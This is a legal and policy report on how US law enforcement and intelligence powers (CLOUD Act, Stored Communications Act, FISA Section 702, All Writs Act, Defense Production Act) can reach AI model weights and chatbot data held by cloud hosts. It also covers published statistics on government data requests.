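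The conclusion is probably right, so an AI developer should not expect much protection just because its host is a GmbH or a Limited company. The Microsoft dispute also supports this. Microsoft's staff could open the emails in that case from the United States, even though the Cologne opinion describes them as stored with Microsoft's Irish subsidiary.

The opinion states what US law would allow but does not estimate how often American authorities use these powers against data in Germany. It also leaves several points open, including whether providers have a general duty to keep data in case the authorities ask for it. German lawyers have disagreed about the practical consequences. Three cited by heise online think companies can still lawfully use Microsoft's cloud software because, they argue, an abstract risk of US access does not make a provider unreliable.

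### A European parent with an American subsidiary

When a cloud provider's parent company is European, US prosecutors can serve an order on its American subsidiary, over which US courts clearly have jurisdiction. However, the subsidiary may not control data held by its parent, because it cannot normally give the parent instructions.

In the decisions that Hemmings and colleagues collect, courts reached different results on whether a subsidiary controls its parent's documents. In 2007 a Missouri court ordered an American subsidiary to produce its German parent's documents. The two companies had overlapping management, and the subsidiary had previously obtained documents from the parent on request. In 1986 a Delaware court found control because the subsidiary was the only seller of its parent's products in the United States. But in 1988 a federal appeals court found no control, even though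 the two companies shared an executive, because he had no power over the parent's records for the subsidiary's benefit. A Connecticut court reached the same result in 2006, partly because the subsidiary did not need the documents or routinely receive them.

Corporate structure does not decide whether a subsidiary controls what its parent holds, but a court will usually want further evidence before finding that it does. The Justice Department has written that the analysis "remains the same regardless of corporate structure". Hemmings and colleagues disagree, and the cases support them.

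Prosecutors can instead direct the order to the parent company. In the *Marc Rich* case in 1982, a grand jury in New York was investigating a Swiss commodities trader for tax evasion, and prosecutors served the subpoena for the Swiss company's records on its New York subsidiary. The appeals court upheld the subpoena because the two companies had allegedly broken US tax law together and part of the scheme had taken place in the United States. A European host that only stored a suspect's files, and was not a suspect itself, would be in a stronger position than Marc Rich.

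In the early 1980s, US investigators looking into drug trafficking served a subpoena on the Miami branch of the Bank of Nova Scotia, a Canadian bank, for customers' records held in the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands and Antigua. The bank was not itself under investigation, and it argued that foreign secrecy laws forbade disclosure, but the courts held it in contempt. The Miami branch belonged to the same legal entity as the branches that held the records, so a European hosting company that enters the American market through a branch probably takes a greater risk than one that sets up a separate company. The Justice Department now requires prosecutors to get written approval before they issue subpoenas of this kind, partly because foreign governments strongly object to them.

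Both of these precedents concerned business records, so they may be less useful to prosecutors seeking a customer's model weights. In the Ireland dispute, Microsoft accepted that a court can make a bank hand over its own records from a branch abroad, but argued that this power does not extend to what a customer keeps in a safe deposit box there. Section 2713 defeats that argument for data the SCA covers. If a court held that the SCA does not cover weights, a provider could make the argument again, and weights that it only stores for a developer look more like the contents of the box than the bank's own records.

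OVHcloud, a French cloud company headquartered in Roubaix, runs its American business through a separate Delaware company, OVH US LLC, which signs its own contracts with customers, according to OVHcloud's *Terms of Service* (2025). OVHcloud's *Cloud Act* statement, on the American company's website, says the company will comply with lawful requests from public authorities, which under the Act "could include data stored outside of the United States". It also says the company will consider asking a court to cancel or change a request, and does not think the Act obliges it to decrypt anything. The statement predates the US agreements with Britain and Australia, so it is several years old. OVHcloud's *How do We Handle Law Enforcement Requests for Customer Data?* adds that the American company releases customer data only in response to a valid and binding court order, and that subpoenas generally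 yield only records such as names and addresses.

The statement clearly matters to customers of the American company, including those whose files the company keeps abroad. It does not settle whether US prosecutors could obtain the weights of a Paris developer that stores them in France under a contract with the French parent. Prosecutors would have to show that OVH US can obtain the weights, or persuade a court that it has jurisdiction over the parent. Other countries may also assert jurisdiction over the parent. OVHcloud (2026) reported that Canada had charged both the French parent and its Canadian subsidiary over an order for customer data.

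### A foreign company that only sells to US customers

The University of Cologne warns that having American customers can be enough to bring a European host under specific jurisdiction in the United States, even if it has no office, staff or subsidiary there. It relies on *Plixer v. Scrutinizer* (2018). Scrutinizer, a German software company, ran an English-language website, took payment in euros and never sent employees to the United States. But it had 156 American customers, who brought in just under $200,000, and it had not tried to block them. When an American company sued it, the court held that Scrutinizer should have expected to be sued in the United States. The university attributes the ruling to the US Supreme Court, but it came from the Court of Appeals for the First Circuit, which covers only Puerto Rico and part of New England, so courts elsewhere do not have to follow it.

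Other US courts use different tests for online business. *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?* describes two. One places websites on a scale by how much they let users interact and do business, and the other depends on whether the company intentionally aimed its conduct at people in the place where the court sits. A host that advertises AI computing to American start-ups and signs them up online would have trouble avoiding US jurisdiction under either test.

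Even so, *Plixer* exposes only some of a foreign host's data to US orders, because specific jurisdiction covers only matters connected with the company's American business. The Cologne opinion likewise limits this jurisdiction to proceedings about the services offered to US customers. A warrant for an American customer's account would probably qualify. If prosecutors wanted the weights of a German developer using the same host, the host could argue that the case was unrelated to its American sales. No court appears to have decided how this limit applies to orders to cloud providers.

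Another obstacle, Swire and Daskal wrote in 2019, is that US law gave courts no means of issuing a warrant to a company outside US territory. A court with jurisdiction over a foreign host might therefore still be unable to send it a warrant, which prosecutors normally use to obtain content. They might try a subpoena, but if a company with no American office or bank account refuses to comply, a US court can seize little from it. In most such cases, a treaty request to the host's own government seems more realistic.

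### How far must a corporate separation go?

An American company that wants to put a European data centre beyond the reach of US orders has to give up control of it, but nobody knows exactly how much control. Hemmings and colleagues suggest that courts might draw an analogy with US banking law, though they would not have to. That law treats a company as controlling a bank if it holds 25 percent or more of any class of voting shares, and presumes that it does not control the bank if it holds less than 5 percent. Hemmings and colleagues think majority ownership may well be enough for control over data, but that 25 percent may be too little if a majority owner objects.

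Selling the shares would not be enough if the same people still ran both companies. In a 1979 dispute over uranium prices, a Chicago court found that an American subsidiary controlled its Canadian parent's documents because the two shared directors and officers and ran their uranium business as a single unit. Courts are also more willing to look past corporate boundaries to obtain evidence than to make owners pay a company's debts, because only the second could discourage investment.

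Internal rules offer even less protection. An American parent could instruct its European subsidiary to refuse all head-office requests for customer data, but it could also withdraw that instruction, so a court would probably still find legal control. To have a strong case that it lacks control, the American company would probably have to give up its controlling stake, its power to appoint the managers, any contractual right to the data and its staff's working access to the systems. It might achieve this by only licensing its software to an independent European operator, an arrangement some sovereign clouds attempt.

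Software updates make even that arrangement uncertain. The European operator may run everything itself but install updates that the American company writes, and such an update could in principle copy weights out of the data centre. Prosecutors might argue that the American company therefore has the practical ability to obtain the weights. That argument is probably wrong, because the company would have to build a new means of access, and courts largely discount even existing access that a company has never used. But this is an inference from cases about paper files and databases, and the point appears to be untested.

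A host can also block its own access to data by technical means, for example by storing only encrypted data and keeping no key. According to the University of Cologne opinion, such a host would probably lack possession or control under the SCA. The opinion nevertheless questions whether this is a safe way to avoid disclosure, because US courts punish companies that destroy or fail to keep relevant evidence, and a host that regularly receives orders might have to keep data available for them. That warning seems too strong. The case cited for this duty concerned a party to a civil lawsuit, which must preserve evidence once it knows the evidence is relevant. A host is usually not a party, and the opinion acknowledges that the SCA does not forbid this kind of encryption.

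### What a study of 775 data centres shows

Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, estimated the share of data-centre capacity outside the United States that American companies run. They used an AI search tool to search 193 countries for data-centre projects, checked the results by hand against news reports, government announcements and industry sources, and identified 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries. Their data end in the third quarter of 2024.

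The researchers recorded some information on ownership, but their main estimate concerns operators. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services from it, and they based its nationality on where it was headquartered. Since few projects disclose their computing power, they used the amount of money invested as a substitute.

| Operator's nationality | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
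|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| China | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Same country as the data centre (excluding China) | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign country | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies run fairly few of the projects but many of the most expensive ones. Their share of investment may be higher than the table suggests, because more than a third of the investment has no known operator. Where the operator is known, the American share is about 75 percent. But information on Chinese data centres is scarce, which probably makes the American share look too large.

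Richardson and colleagues then combined their result with an outside estimate that 54 percent of the world's capacity is in the United States. If American companies run 48 percent of the capacity elsewhere, the US government could claim jurisdiction over the operators of about 76 percent of global capacity. They call this a rough approximation.

The figure is relevant to the jurisdiction test but is much weaker evidence of control. It could overstate the reach of US orders because the study's list of American operators includes Equinix, which mainly rents out space and power for customers' own machines and may have no access to what is on them. It could also understate that reach because the study counts OVHcloud as French, although its American subsidiary is subject to US orders and might be able to obtain some data from Europe.

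Investment also does not show where the valuable AI assets are. Model weights take up little storage, so a small site with an American operator could expose a developer to US orders as much as a large one.

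## Can the provider refuse, will the developer be told, and how often are demands made?

A cloud provider can reject a US order that is defective and ask a court to cancel or narrow one that is valid, but it has no general right to refuse. The big providers promise to tell the customer about a demand unless the law forbids it, which it often does. They report that they rarely hand over business customers' files, but their published figures have no category for model weights.

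### How a host handles a demand

Investigators often start with a preservation request, which does not require the host to disclose anything. If they later serve an order, Google counts any disclosure under that type of order, according to its *Requests for User Information FAQs*.

The host's lawyers then check the order. According to Microsoft's *Government Requests for Customer Data Report*, the company may reject an order that is unsigned, too broad, addressed to the wrong company, or the wrong type for the data requested. OpenAI (2026) requires valid legal process that is consistent with international human rights norms, except in emergencies that threaten death or serious injury.

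Microsoft insists on a warrant for content, which it defines as what customers "create, communicate, and store" on its services. A file of model weights in Azure storage fits that definition, so Microsoft would presumably reject a subpoena for one, even though the wording of the Stored Communications Act (SCA) might allow it.

Next, the host tries to redirect the investigators to its customer. According to AWS's *Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act*, Amazon's cloud business makes every reasonable effort to do this for enterprise customers. Google also advises governments to approach enterprise customers first. Google's *Enterprise Cloud requests for customer information* defines an enterprise customer of its cloud platform as one it bills through offline invoicing, so a start-up that pays for its processors online by card may not count. Microsoft's definition is wider and generally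 includes any organisation that buys an Azure subscription.

If the investigators still want the data from the host, the host notifies the customer where the law allows and decides whether to object. It can object by asking the prosecutors to narrow the request, by going to court, or both. A host that loses, or does not object, copies the data described in the order and delivers it. AWS promises to disclose only the minimum necessary, which might be one month of messages for a mailbox but would normally be the entire file of weights for a model. Hosts have little financial reason to resist, because US law generally protects a provider from its customer's lawsuits if it obeys a valid order.

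### The motion to quash in section 2703(h)

The CLOUD Act gave providers a specific way to object when an order would make them break foreign law. Under section 2703(h), a provider can ask the court to modify or quash (cancel) an order for the contents of a customer's communications. It has 14 days from receiving the order, unless the government agrees to a longer period or the court grants one on a request made within those 14 days. The provider must reasonably believe that:

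- the customer is not a US person and does not reside in the United States;
- disclosure would create a "material risk" that the provider would violate the laws of a "qualifying foreign government".

The U.S. Congress set a stricter standard for granting the motion than for filing it. The court must let the government respond, and can modify or quash the order only if it makes three findings. First, disclosure would actually cause the provider to violate the foreign law, rather than just create a material risk of a violation. Second, the customer is not a US person and does not reside in the United States. Third, the interests of justice, based on all the circumstances, require the court to modify or quash the order.

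That last finding depends on comity, which means that the court weighs the foreign state's interests against those of its own government. The Act tells the court to consider, as appropriate:

- the interests of the United States, including those of the investigating agency;
- the foreign government's interest in preventing the disclosure;
- the penalties that the provider or its employees are likely to face abroad;
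- the customer's location, nationality and ties to the United States;
- the provider's own ties to and presence in the United States;
- the importance of the data to the investigation;
- the chance of getting the data promptly by means with "less serious negative consequences";
- the interests of a foreign authority, if US investigators sought the order on its behalf.

If a large American host objected to an order for weights, several of these factors would favour the government. The host has a large presence in the United States, and the weights might be the main evidence in the case. The host's best argument would probably be that investigators could get what they need in a less damaging way, such as by asking the developer or testing the model on the host's machines. The list does not mention harm to the customer, so a court would have to consider a developer's permanent loss of control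 over its model under the "negative consequences" factor or as one of the general circumstances.

While the motion is pending, the provider must preserve the data but does not have to produce it, unless the court finds that waiting would cause serious harm, such as danger to someone's life. This delay may be the most useful part of the procedure for a developer, because a later ruling cannot undo the copying of its weights.

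However, the motion covers only content, so it cannot stop an order for usage records, and it would not apply to weights if a court decided they are not content. Only the provider can file it, so a developer would have to persuade its host to act. Because OpenAI and Anthropic are US persons under the Act, a host cannot use the motion to protect their weights, even those stored in London. A British start-up that reincorporates in Delaware to attract American investors would also lose this protection.

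### Countries without an executive agreement

The American host of the Berlin start-up in the earlier example could not file this motion. A conflict with a foreign country's law is grounds for the motion only if that country has an executive agreement in force with the United States and its laws give providers similar opportunities to object. Only the United Kingdom and Australia have such agreements, so a conflict with German or EU law does not qualify. AWS tells customers that the Act recognised providers' right to challenge requests that conflict with another country's laws, but it does not mention this restriction.

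To get an agreement, a country has to remove legal barriers to US orders, so the motion is available for the countries where conflicts should be rarest. Some conflicts may remain even in those countries. *Written Testimony of Richard Salgado* (2025) cites a Justice Department complaint that some UK providers are reluctant to answer US orders because of "lingering data protection concerns". The British government is considering a change in the law to reassure them.

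For Germany, the host would have to rely on common-law comity, an older doctrine developed by judges. The CLOUD Act expressly preserves it for orders that the statutory motion does not cover. The law firm CMS's *Demystifying the debate on the US CLOUD Act vs European/UK Data Sovereignty* explains that the doctrine can excuse a company that has tried in good faith to avoid the conflict but is still likely to face severe sanctions abroad. The Act does not impose the 14-day limit on this defence or restrict it to content and foreign customers. But the Act also does not guarantee that the host can keep the data until the court decides. The outcome is hard to predict, and a court held the Bank of Nova Scotia in contempt despite foreign secrecy laws.

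As far as CMS knows, cloud providers have not tested this defence in court, probably because the US government has so far avoided seeking European companies' data. A Justice Department policy, which AWS dates to May 2023, requires prosecutors to have approval from the department's Office of International Affairs before they get an order against a US provider for evidence they know is abroad. The policy does not apply when prosecutors do not know where the data is, and the department can change it.

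When an American developer keeps its weights in London, it is unclear whether the host can object that a US order conflicts with British law. Section 2703(h) describes its motion as the "sole basis" for objecting to a conflict with a qualifying government's law, which suggests that the host cannot rely on common-law comity. But the host cannot use the motion because the developer is a US person, and the Act preserves common-law comity for orders outside the motion, so a court could still allow the objection.

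### Nondisclosure orders

Providers may normally tell a customer that they have received an order. But under section 2705(b) of the SCA, a court must forbid this if it finds reason to believe that telling the customer would have one of five consequences. Paul, Weiss' *DC Circuit Limits Scope of Non-Disclosure Orders Under the Stored Communications Act* lists them as danger to a person's life or safety, flight from prosecution, destruction of evidence, intimidation of witnesses, and otherwise seriously jeopardising an investigation or delaying a trial. The last of these could apply to many investigations.

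Investigators with a warrant do not have to notify the developer. If a nondisclosure order also bars the provider from doing so, the developer may not learn of the warrant until that order expires. In the meantime, the developer cannot contest the warrant, suggest a narrower one or ask how the agency will secure its copy of the weights. Only the provider can object, and it may not know which model a file contains or how much damage a leak would do.

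Microsoft says it notifies customers once a nondisclosure order expires. A customer whose emails the government has read can then at least try to keep them out of a trial. A developer can try to do the same with its weights, but a copy may already have been on government computers for months, and the developer cannot check who has used it.

Courts have begun to look at these orders more closely. In July 2025, the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit struck down an order that let prosecutors silence the recipient of any subpoena they issued in an investigation over the following year. The social network X had challenged the order, and the court held that a judge, not the prosecutors, must decide whether disclosure would cause one of the listed harms. An order can still cover several subpoenas if the judge makes findings for all of them. Law360's *DC Circ. Gag Order Rulings Reveal A Digital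 Privacy Paradox* points out that the public may never learn whether investigators followed the required process.

X had lost an earlier case in 2023, when it was still called Twitter. It had argued that a nondisclosure order accompanying a search warrant violated its right to free speech. According to *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, by Smith, Cooney and colleagues, X then asked the Supreme Court to consider whether a court must settle such a challenge before it makes the provider comply with the warrant. If the answer is no, a host may have to hand over a developer's weights while still arguing about whether it can tell the developer.

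Congress may limit how long the secrecy can last. On 31 August 2026 the House unanimously passed the NDO Fairness Act. According to the Office of Rep. Scott Fitzgerald's *Rep. Fitzgerald's NDO Fairness Act Passes House of Representatives* (2026), the bill would ensure that people learn within 90 days that the government has searched their data, and let them request a copy of what it received. The House has now passed the bill three times (Reform Government Surveillance, *RGS Applauds Third Passage of the NDO Fairness Act*, 2026), but it still needs the Senate's approval.

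The CLOUD Act contains a small exception to secrecy. If the customer is a national or resident of a qualifying country, the provider may tell a designated authority there that a US order for content exists, even if the provider is under a nondisclosure order. The British government could therefore learn of a warrant for a British developer's weights before the developer does. The provider could not notify the German government this way, because Germany is not a qualifying country.

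### What hosts promise their customers

AWS has written its main promises into a supplement to its data processing agreement. It commits to redirect investigators to the customer where it reasonably can, notify the customer if the law permits, and challenge requests that are too broad or that conflict with EU or member state law.

Microsoft says that if a nondisclosure order applies, it tries to get the agency's permission to inform a suitable person at the customer. It also says it will go to court against a secrecy order that the law does not support. It says only that it "may" contest the demand for data itself "if appropriate", but it promises to challenge any government's demand for data belonging to a foreign public body. Google says it tries to narrow overly broad requests and sometimes objects to producing anything.

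Developers make similar promises to the people who use their models. Anthropic says it notifies users about government requests unless it believes the law forbids this or there is an emergency, and that it encourages agencies to ask the customer first.

These promises make it more likely that a developer will hear about an order and that its host will contest it, but they do not let the host ignore a valid order or a nondisclosure order. Data processing agreements exist mainly to protect personal data, which may not include model weights, so a developer should check whether its host's promises cover weights.

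### How often hosts hand over business data

AWS publishes the most prominent figure. It says that since it began reporting this statistic in 2020, it has not disclosed to the US government any enterprise or government customer's content stored outside the United States. In its more detailed answer, AWS states that this was true as of June 2025.

That statistic is useful evidence for a European company with files in a European data centre. It is less informative about large AI developers because it excludes content stored in the United States. If prosecutors obtained a model's weights from an AWS data centre in Virginia, the count would still be zero. The statistic also excludes account records, individual customers and disclosures to other governments.

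Microsoft publishes more detail. From July to December 2025, law enforcement agencies around the world made 27,412 requests for consumer data but only 190 for enterprise customers' data. In 96 of the 190 cases, Microsoft rejected the request, the agency withdrew it or went to the customer instead, or there was no data to give. Microsoft had to disclose content in 45 cases, 31 of them to US agencies, and only records in the other 49.

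Three of the enterprise customers whose content went to US agencies were non-US organisations whose data Microsoft stored outside the United States. One was in the EU or the European Free Trade Association (EFTA), which includes Switzerland and Norway. For the second half of 2024, CMS reported five such customers, none of them in the EU or EFTA. The newer figure shows that US agencies do sometimes get European organisations' content from an American host, which slightly weakens CMS's suggestion that the government has avoided such data.

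None of the enterprise disclosures in late 2025 included content belonging to a commercial, public-sector or educational customer of Azure, Microsoft's main cloud platform. This is the closest published evidence on the disclosure of model weights, because a developer would normally rent Azure machines to train or run its models. Unlike the AWS statistic, it covers every data centre and every country's law enforcement agencies, but only for six months.

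Google's numbers are larger but less informative about businesses. Google's *Global requests for user information* counts 236,520 government requests in the first half of 2024, about 19 times as many as in the second half of 2009. Google disclosed some information in 82 percent of cases. Google Cloud reported that 282 of 81,785 requests in the second half of 2019 concerned enterprise customers. The company stressed how small that share was, but it produced data in 152 cases involving its office software, more than half of the 282.

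### Demands for chatbot conversations

The two documented warrants described earlier, which Homeland Security Investigations served on OpenAI and the FBI served on xAI, are probably a small part of the total. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* and its earlier reports show a steep rise in requests, while Anthropic has received very few. In the table, content requests to Anthropic seek data such as users' prompts and the model's responses, while non-content requests seek details such as a user's name and email address.

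| Company | Period | Content requests | Non-content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July–December 2024 | 13 | 57 | 1 |
| OpenAI | July–December 2025 | 75 | 224 | 10 |
| OpenAI | January–June 2026 | 146 | 620 | 28 |
| Anthropic | July–December 2025 | 2 | 20 | 0 |

Content requests to OpenAI rose about elevenfold in eighteen months. Growing use of chatbots surely explains some of the increase, but investigators also seem to have learned that chat histories can be evidence. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of its 75 content requests, covering 84 accounts. Anthropic disclosed data in response to both of its requests, which covered eight accounts. It also received seven requests to preserve data, covering 29 accounts.

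These numbers are still tiny compared with Google's, but they count only requests made to the developers. A business that uses a model through Amazon or Microsoft may have its prompts on the host's systems. A demand for those prompts would go to the host, which would probably count it with its other enterprise requests.

### Orders under the UK agreement

Salgado reports that the United Kingdom sent 20,142 orders to US providers. Of these, 20,105 were made under its Investigatory Powers Act, mostly for wiretaps, and 37 were overseas production orders for stored communications data. The United States sent 63 orders to UK providers over about the same period, and all but one sought stored information.

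British authorities say that in the first half of 2024 the agreement contributed directly to 368 arrests and the seizure of 3.5 tons of illegal drugs. But the Justice Department's report does not give the share of orders that produced anything useful, so readers cannot tell how well targeted the orders were.

This suggests that users' conversations with AI are more exposed than stored models. British agencies use the agreement mainly to intercept communications, which could include prompts. Microsoft reported between 500 and 999 UK orders for content under the agreement in the first half of 2025, but the range does not show what kind of content the agencies wanted.

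### What the figures leave out

Microsoft says its published totals include demands that came with nondisclosure orders. In late 2025, 32 percent of the US legal demands it received came with such an order, and federal agencies accounted for 1,473 of the 1,823 orders. A developer cannot tell from the totals whether any of these secret demands was for its own data.

National-security demands are harder to assess because US law lets companies report them only in wide ranges and after a delay. Microsoft received between 0 and 499 orders for content under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in the first half of 2025. They affected between 33,500 and 33,999 accounts, although Microsoft notes that one person may have several accounts. Anthropic reported between 0 and 99 national-security demands of all kinds for 2024, so it may have received none. According to Microsoft, a company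 that receives a FISA order may never disclose the order's existence, so a developer might not learn of one even years later.

The reports also have no category for model weights. Microsoft and Google sort demands by customer type, OpenAI and Anthropic by whether the demands seek content, and Oracle (2026) by the type of order. An order for a complete frontier model would probably appear as one request concerning one account, just like an order for a single mailbox.

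OpenAI and Anthropic report requests for their users' data, and a developer's own weights are not user data. A grand jury subpoena requiring OpenAI to produce its weights would therefore seem to fall outside its published figures, even without a nondisclosure order.

### Does it matter that demands are rare?

CMS argues that most European organisations should worry less about the CLOUD Act, partly because of "very low real enforcement to date". It recommends that they sort their work by sensitivity and reserve the strictest protection for what needs it. Microsoft's experience supports this view for ordinary businesses, since it gets tens of thousands of demands a year and well under one percent seek enterprise data. If a company stores invoices and staff emails with an American host, US investigators are very unlikely to take them from the host without the company knowing.

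The same figures are much weaker evidence about a leading AI developer. They cover huge numbers of customers, most of whom hold nothing a government would especially want. Only a few companies have the weights of a frontier model, so a low average rate does not show how often governments would seek them. A single disclosure would also do much more harm.

Even when a model is valuable, criminal investigators would often not need its weights, and they have good practical reasons to ask the developer first. The absence of any known warrant for weights is therefore unsurprising. It is mildly reassuring about criminal investigations, but hardly so about intelligence agencies, which might want a model for its capabilities and whose numbers of demands are made public only as ranges.

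## Which other US powers reach AI models?

A government can order a company to disclose data, give technical help or stop providing a service. Warrants and subpoenas mostly compel disclosure. The US government also has powers that Congress created for intelligence, defence and trade, and some of them reach AI models in ways that a criminal investigation cannot. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two newest models. Customers around the world lost access, although the department had not asked for the models' weights.

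| Power | What it can compel | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act | Disclosure, and help with collecting the data | Targets must be non-US persons abroad; the law expired in June 2026, but collection continues until March 2027 |
| National security letters | Disclosure of basic customer records | No content |
| All Writs Act | Technical assistance with another court order | The burden must be reasonable |
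| Defense Production Act | Supply of goods and services; disclosure of information about an industry | Unclear whether it covers products a company does not already make |
| Export controls | A halt to sending weights abroad and, more doubtfully, to serving foreign users | The government gets no copy of the weights |

### Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which Congress added in 2008, lets intelligence agencies collect foreign intelligence through American companies without a court order for each target. The target must be a non-US person whom the agencies reasonably believe to be outside the United States. The agencies do not have to suspect the target of a crime or of working for a foreign government.

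The Section 702 procedure begins with a certification, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence write rules on whom agencies may target, how they must handle Americans' information and when they may search the collected data. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews these rules, but not individual targets, and can approve them for up to a year. The government can then send directives to "electronic communication service providers", which must help it collect the targets' data. A provider can challenge a directive in the same court. If a provider refuses to comply, the government can ask the court to compel it, and disobeying the court's order risks contempt.

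The term "provider" already covered telephone companies, email services and remote computing services. In April 2024 Congress added any other service provider with access to equipment that is or may be used to carry or store communications. It exempted places such as homes, hotels and restaurants.

This addition could matter for AI data centres. A landlord that supplies only the building probably falls outside the Stored Communications Act (SCA), but it may well be a provider under the 2024 wording because its staff have physical access to the machines. The government could then direct it to help agents reach a customer's equipment. A bill in Congress, S. 3893, would narrow the definition again.

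Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, a day after the House failed to extend it. The law had never lapsed before, according to EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026). Collection has continued because the court reportedly approved a new certification in March, and existing orders and directives stay in force until they run out. Sledge (2026) gives the end date as 17 March 2027 in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*.

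Refusing to obey seems unwise for a provider that already has a directive, although some commentators have suggested that providers could now do so. In 2008, the court held that it could still enforce directives issued under an earlier surveillance law that had expired, and the Congressional Research Service notes that providers also keep their protection from lawsuits. A host that has never received a directive might have a better case, because it could argue that the transition rules preserve old directives without allowing new ones. The government would reply that the March authorisation is itself still in force.

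Sledge reports that in November 2026 the senior Democrats on the two congressional intelligence committees were trying to renew the law before the new Congress sits. Senator Ron Wyden and other privacy advocates opposed renewal without major reforms, such as a warrant requirement. If Congress does nothing, after March the agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target and will have to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

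### A foreign developer's weights on an American host

No court appears to have said publicly whether agencies can use section 702 to copy model weights. A foreign developer would meet the targeting test because FISA treats companies as persons. An American cloud company is clearly a provider. The harder requirement is that the agencies must be seeking foreign intelligence, which includes information about a foreign power that relates to US national defence or foreign affairs.

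The weights of a model built for a foreign army would probably qualify, since an agency that ran the model could learn what the army's systems can do. The weights of a Berlin start-up's model for reading medical scans almost certainly would not. The answer is less clear for commercial laboratories with strong general-purpose models and some government customers, and might depend on how broadly the court reads "relates to".

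Section 702 probably allows the agencies to collect a model's weights when the model has clear military or intelligence links. They have long used the law to obtain stored data as well as live messages, and weights in a storage account are stored data. A developer could still object that the law exists to monitor communications, and that copying a model is more like taking equipment. The practical risk may be small, because a developer with such links is unlikely to leave its best weights with an American host.

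American developers are much better protected from this power. A company incorporated in the United States normally counts as a US person under FISA, so the agencies could not target OpenAI or Anthropic to get their model weights. A British start-up that reincorporates in Delaware would gain the same protection, but its host could no longer use section 2703(h) to object to a warrant on its behalf.

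Foreign users' prompts are more exposed than model weights. If a foreign official asks an American chatbot to improve a negotiating brief, the conversation is much like an email to a colleague. The agencies could target the official and direct the chatbot company to hand over the conversation, and the official would probably never find out.

### National security letters

The FBI can use a national security letter to demand customer records from a communications provider without a judge's approval. It must certify that the records are relevant to an investigation into international terrorism or foreign spying. It can also forbid the provider from revealing the letter, though the provider can have a court review the ban.

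These letters compel only the disclosure of details such as a customer's name, address, length of service and billing records. The FBI could use one to find out who pays for a large cluster of AI processors, but not to obtain prompts, outputs or weights. No letter to an AI company appears to have become public.

### The All Writs Act

The All Writs Act of 1789 lets federal courts issue orders needed to make their other orders effective. Prosecutors use it to obtain technical assistance. If a warrant allows agents to search a locked phone, for example, a judge may be able to order the manufacturer to help open it. Under a 1977 Supreme Court decision about a telephone company, courts consider whether the help is necessary, how closely the company is connected to the matter and whether the burden on it is reasonable.

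In 2015 and 2016, the FBI tried to use the All Writs Act to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused because the government wanted "authority that Congress chose not to confer" (Rozenshtein 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*). In the best-known case, over a phone used by a gunman in San Bernardino, California, the FBI found another way to unlock the phone and dropped its request. No appeals court decided how much help the Act can require.

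A court could probably order a host to give routine help with a warrant for weights, such as identifying the disks that hold a particular model. An order requiring a developer to retrain its model so that it stops refusing requests would be much closer to the demand on Apple, and would probably fail for the same reason. There is no publicly known order of either kind against an AI company.

### The Defense Production Act

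The Defense Production Act gives the government a stronger basis for such demands, because Congress wrote it to compel production. The Act dates from the Korean War, and Rozenshtein, a law professor and former Justice Department lawyer, describes several powers in it that could apply to AI:

- The government can move its orders ahead of other customers' orders. It does this regularly, including for software and IT services.
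- The president can require a capable company to accept a contract, and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities". Governments used the allocation power to ration metals during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic, but it is otherwise largely untested.
- The government can gather information about an industry. President Biden used this power to make AI companies report on their training, safety tests and model weights, in an order that the government has since rescinded.

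The power to move orders ahead could affect hosts directly. A defence agency could use it to take processors that a host had promised to an AI developer, without accessing the developer's data.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until that Friday to let the military use its model without restrictions. Otherwise, the Pentagon would either declare the company a "supply chain risk" or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it tailor the model to military needs, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). Anthropic had refused to let the military use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

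Whether the Act would have supported Hegseth depends on what he wanted. If he wanted Claude as it was, without the contract terms that ruled out those uses, the government could argue that it was buying an existing product on different terms. Anthropic could reply that the restrictions are part of the product and that it does not sell Claude to anyone without them. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording of the allocation power arguably favours the government. If Hegseth wanted Anthropic to retrain the model, he would have been asking for something closer to a new product, which the Act does not clearly authorise. By default, the Act's regulations also let companies reject orders for items they do not supply. Forced retraining might also violate the company's right to free speech, but courts have not settled that question.

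Neither demand was for a copy of the weights. Anthropic could make the same objection to an order for one, because it does not sell copies of its leading models. But the government's reply would be stronger than in the retraining case, since the weights already exist and copying them takes little work. The argument appears to be untested.

Hegseth did not carry out the threat to use the Act. Common Dreams reported that he instead ordered the supply-chain designation and said the department must have "full, unrestricted access" for every lawful purpose. Anthropic has fought the designation in court. Rozenshtein points out that it is hard to call a company a security risk while claiming its technology is so essential that the government must compel access to it. He also notes that a threat can change a company's behaviour even if the government would lose in court.

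Most of the Defense Production Act was due to expire on 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). At least some of its powers seem to have survived, since the Trump administration was still planning to use it in October to increase fuel production (CBS News, *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*).

### Voluntary access before release

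Conner (2026) argues in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI …* that the US government now in effect licenses the most capable AI models. The policy was voluntary at first. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026.

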